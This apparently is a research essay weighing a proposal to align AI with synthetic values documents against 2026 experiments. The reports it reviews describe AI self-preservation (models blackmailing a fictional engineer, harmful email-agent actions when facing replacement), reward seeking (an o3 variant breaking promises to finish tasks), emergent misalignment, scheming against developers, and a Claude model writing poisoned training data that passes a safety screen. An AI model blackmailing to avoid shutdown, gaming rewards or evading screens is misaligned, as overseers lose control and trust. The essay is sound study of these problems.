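Noosphere89's proposal to test AIs in simulated worlds depends on the AIs not knowing they are in a simulation. One commenter argued that a model good enough to handle real problems would also be good at working out whether its surroundings were real. Another compared hiding the simulation to securing a computer system, where even a dedicated team cannot think of everything that equally intelligent people might try.

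Noosphere89 replied that a model raised almost entirely on synthetic data would have no reason to suspect anything, because it would have nothing real to compare the synthetic data with. Noosphere89 later became less confident, and thought that keeping the necessary clues out of the data might be easy in theory but difficult in practice.

This objection weakens the tests more than the four steps. A model can learn from documents about values even if it recognizes that developers wrote them. But the tests were Noosphere89's answer to Yudkowsky's point about having only one try, and without them developers would have fewer safe chances to find out that the values data had failed.

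### Whether companies would do the work

Several commenters thought the plan might work if AI companies were patient, but didn't expect them to be. The companies are racing one another, and one commenter expected them to patch visible problems instead of finding the causes. Noosphere89 replied that companies want synthetic data anyway. Human text is limited and contains few examples of superhuman performance, while programs can generate and check practice problems in mathematics and coding. A company already building a system for such data could add documents about values at little extra cost. One skeptic agreed that this might not be "much of a tax at all".

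The estimate of $400,000 to $4 million supports Noosphere89's claim about the cost of generating the text, but it leaves out the time needed to decide what the documents should contain, test the model and start again if it fails. A company in a race would be most tempted to skip this work, and Noosphere89 agreed that some companies would skip precautions. Noosphere89 still put the chance of aligning AI in that case at 20–50%, reasoning that alignment requires a lot of engineering but no new insights. Noosphere89 called those odds "very dangerous" and wanted less racing, though not a complete halt.

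Another commenter argued that even a good case for optimism was not enough when a mistake could cause extinction, and that nobody about to build a dangerous AGI should rely on these arguments. Noosphere89 agreed that the arguments "aren't strong enough for that", but maintained that the evidence ruled out Yudkowsky's picture of near-certain doom. Noosphere89 would still accept building such a system if developers also used control measures, which limit the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned. For example, models trained on more values data could monitor models that developers trust less. The commenter was highly confident that companies would not apply such measures consistently. Noosphere89 considered both outcomes plausible, and said this worry was a large part of the reason for not putting the probability of extinction below 0.1–1%.

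## Experiments that change the data and measure the model

Since 2024, several groups have added documents about good AI behavior to a model's training, much as Noosphere89 proposed, and measured what the model did afterwards. None of them set out to test Noosphere89's claims, so their experiments match those claims only loosely. But the results are more direct evidence than comparisons with brains or evolution, because the researchers changed the data and kept most of the training the same.

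### Adding documents about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models misbehave partly because their training text is full of AIs that misbehave. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. The first model got ordinary text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the text. The other two got ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations taking a misaligned action, while the other's showed them taking the aligned action, often after considering the alternative.

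The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which the model picked the bad action. The researchers had based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of the questions and held back the rest to see whether the effect would carry over to questions the documents weren't based on.

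| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last row supports Noosphere89's proposal that values data make up at least 0.1–1% of the training set. The first row is harder to reconcile with Noosphere89's other claim, that ordinary human data brings an AI most of the way to human values. The model trained on ordinary text chose the aligned action only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Its small size may have limited its ability to follow some questions, but it did worse than the model trained on little text about AI. Its low score seems to come partly from what people write about AI, rather than from what they write about right and wrong.

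Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. This counts against relying on the models Millidge imagined, which would be trained on data with almost no bad examples, because a model trained without examples of a temptation has not learned to refuse it.

All four models then went through the same post-training, on worked examples and preferences between answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI scored 9%, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Average performance on seven tests of ability fell slightly, by 2 to 4 percentage points. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent.

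### Early and late documents

Noosphere89's plan puts the values data in early, and Tice and colleagues compared different timings. After post-training, the misalignment score was 13.2% for a model that had received the documents throughout its earlier training and 15.2% for one that had received them only in the last 1% of that training. With one training run for each, that difference is too small to mean much. The late version also used only about 500 million synthetic tokens, a little under 0.1% of everything the model had trained on, compared with 5.5 billion for the early version. An amount near the bottom of Noosphere89's range therefore worked nearly as well as the larger amount, and inserting the data early had no clear advantage.

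This doesn't refute Noosphere89's reason for acting early, which was to give a model good values before it could hide bad ones. The models in this experiment were too weak for sophisticated deception, so it could not show whether early documents prevent it. Tice and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that having good values at the start of post-training might keep a model from picking up a bad goal during post-training and then protecting it.

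The effect was much weaker when OpenAI tried the same documents on a more capable model, similar to its o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the documents about aligned AI and another on a similar amount about misaligned AI. They then gave both copies reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. The copy trained on documents about aligned AI still did better on two-option questions like those above. On most conversational tests, the two did about equally well, and both did at least as well as a copy trained without the documents. On tests of the models as agents, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents about either kind of AI may make alignment more salient to a model. If so, the values in the documents matter less than their subject, which would make it hard to steer a model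 with such documents.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic had better results with richer documents. In a test, earlier Claude models had blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In response, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. With a large set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

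Anthropic and OpenAI rewarded different things in reinforcement learning, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Anthropic's tasks rewarded harmless behavior, so the documents and the rewards both trained the model toward it. OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct answers and working code. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

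They also found that training on examples of good behavior alone worked surprisingly poorly. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do something unethical in situations much like the test, and its rate of misaligned behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice worked equally well with far less data.

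In the second step of Noosphere89's plan, a reward model selects the best data. Kutasov and colleagues tried something similar, selecting examples with the model that scored answers in their ordinary training, and this worked even worse than screening out the bad behavior. They think the model was bad at judging how an AI should behave in such situations. The plan therefore needs a reward model that can already identify which examples show good values.

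In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show why explanations help. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same conversations, in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a belief in affordable goods, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Yudkowsky worried in item 21 that many goals fit the same good behavior, and in this small case the documents determined which goal the model learned.

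Li and colleagues then trained two larger models on documents about self-preservation and tested them as company email agents that discover they may be replaced. Training on the documents and then on examples of good behavior cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents alone nor the same examples alone produced rates nearly as low. In one model, examples with written-out reasoning did nearly as well once there were enough of them, so the documents may add less when developers do a lot of post-training. The method also works for values that have little to do with how AIs should behave. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, report a score of 77% on a test of compassion for animals after training on 3,000 documents, compared with 40% after ordinary instruction training.

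But a few contrary examples can undo most of the effect of many documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the two later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with 2% of the examples (164) favoring the cheapest crew, and the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally.

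This is strong evidence that data matter, but it is also a serious problem for the plan. The 164 examples and the documents are both data, but the examples came later and looked more like the task. Real post-training uses huge numbers of examples and rewards, and developers can hardly guarantee that fewer than 2% of them conflict with the values they want.

The model also generalized poorly to rules that appeared in the documents but not in the examples of behavior it was trained on. After training on examples that covered five of the charter's seven clauses, it followed the other two 53% of the time. This was better than the 19% for a model that had never seen the charter, but still too low to rely on.

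### Data with unexpected effects

Emergent misalignment is the best-known reason to doubt that developers can predict what their data will do. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect in many other conditions, including reinforcement learning. In one set of experiments with 6,000 examples, the effect first appeared when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad. Wang and colleagues also reversed it easily, reducing misalignment to 0.5% with 35 steps of training on correct health advice. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about aligned AI did not prevent emergent misalignment.

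The data alone do not explain why the lesson spreads so widely. A model that learned to write bad code but otherwise behaved as before would also fit the examples. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn this narrow lesson if researchers add a penalty to the training. Without the penalty, models tend to learn the broad lesson, which fits the training data better and is more robust to small changes in the model. This tendency is an inductive bias, and here it determines whether the model acquires one bad habit or becomes generally malicious. Noosphere89's view that data matter much more than inductive bias looks too strong in this case, although the bias may partly reflect what the model learned in pretraining.

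Developers could still avoid the problem if they could recognize harmful data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model try to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. It succeeded when given enough attempts. The Claude model was trying to beat the screen, so the result is weak evidence of how often such data arise by accident.

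Training data can also pass on a behavior it doesn't show, without any clever disguise. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and another copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. But when the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

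In the proposed explanation, the model accounts for the odd lists by giving a weight *a* to the task of listing numbers and a weight *b* to the name, with the two adding up to 1. If every list comes from Michael, the data can't separate *a* from *b*, and the model puts most of the weight on the task. Ordinary lists involve the same task without the German influence, so they push *a* towards 0 and *b* towards 1. The name can then trigger the behavior in any conversation. Clarke and colleagues found a similar pattern with examples of cheating on tasks. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the prompt resembled the one used with the cheating examples.

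This result strongly supports the view that data shape behavior. But it undermines the idea of scoring documents one at a time, as Noosphere89's reward model would, because a document that is harmless in one training set may be harmful in another.

Newer tools evaluate examples by their likely effect on the model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a way to calculate how each example would adjust the model, and finds that examples with very different content can change the model in similar ways. Some harmful examples look benign, such as records of a software tool failing. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) instead uses AI models to predict which examples will cause misalignment. Removing those examples from a set of chatbot conversations often reduced misalignment, even though the conversations had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. These methods make steering more plausible than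 if developers could only read the documents, but neither fully solves the problem.

### Rewards and what a model aims at

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines how reinforcement learning affects a model's aims. A model that aims to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one that aims for a high score, as long as the scoring rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on synthetic documents in which the grader (the program that scores the model's work) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise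 to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

The copies from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For the earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during reinforcement learning. The documents affected what the model believed about its grader, and the rewards affected how much those beliefs influenced its behavior. Noosphere89's critics had drawn much the same distinction between knowledge and aims.

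The effect may not be universal, since vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such change. Still, Højmark and colleagues give a general reason to expect reward-seeking in some training runs. They argue that following the grader's preferences scores well on many tasks, so further reinforcement learning should make models more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which should make such arguments easier to test. Training on many tasks need not be harmful, since Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training improved Claude's behavior. The outcome probably depends on whether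 the rewards are good enough that honest work also scores well across the tasks.

Noosphere89 could answer that the tasks and scoring rules are also data. The o3 result would then not count against the claim, because the later version had trained on more data. This definition also makes the claim much harder to refute, since nearly everything developers do after choosing an architecture and an optimizer would count as supplying data.

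But the argument then gives less support to the plan. The fact that rewards and documents together shape an AI's values is no reason to think that documents will have more influence when the two conflict. In one of Baines and colleagues' experiments, training on documents about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points when worked examples came next, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning came next. Models that reasoned before choosing sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Developers also have less control over the data from reinforcement learning, because the model may find unanticipated ways to score well.

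### Whether fabricated documents could backfire

The LessWrong post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a different worry about documents that work as intended. Its author expects capable models to notice that the stories about good AIs are fabricated, because no other text mentions those stories. A model that also understands its own situation might then see itself as a child whose parents lied about the outside world, and come to distrust its developers. The author calls this speculative, but thinks it could produce a model that schemes against its developers in ways that are hard to detect.

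This training text is 99% ordinary, so Noosphere89's reply about simulated worlds does not apply here. That reply was that the model would have nothing real to compare them with.

A researcher on alignment pretraining answered that a model with good initial values seems less likely to resent its earlier training than a neutral model is to resent later attempts to change it. The author also cited a finding that models learn to give less weight to unreliable documents, but the researcher cited a newer one that a source's reliability made little difference. The author replied that the newer study used about 20 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion, and that beliefs which contradict a model's general knowledge remained brittle. Højmark and colleagues' experiment somewhat supports the researcher, since o3 acted on synthetic documents whose claims were false and often implausible.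 But o3 may not be capable enough for its results to settle a worry about much stronger models.

Another commenter doubted that a model would have the necessary awareness during pretraining. It might recall the documents later, but by then they would already have given it a good starting point, and it would have seen many other kinds of synthetic text. The author thought a model would still distinguish practice problems from false accounts of the world. All three also supported an easy precaution, which is to tell the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. The researcher doubted that this would make the documents less effective.
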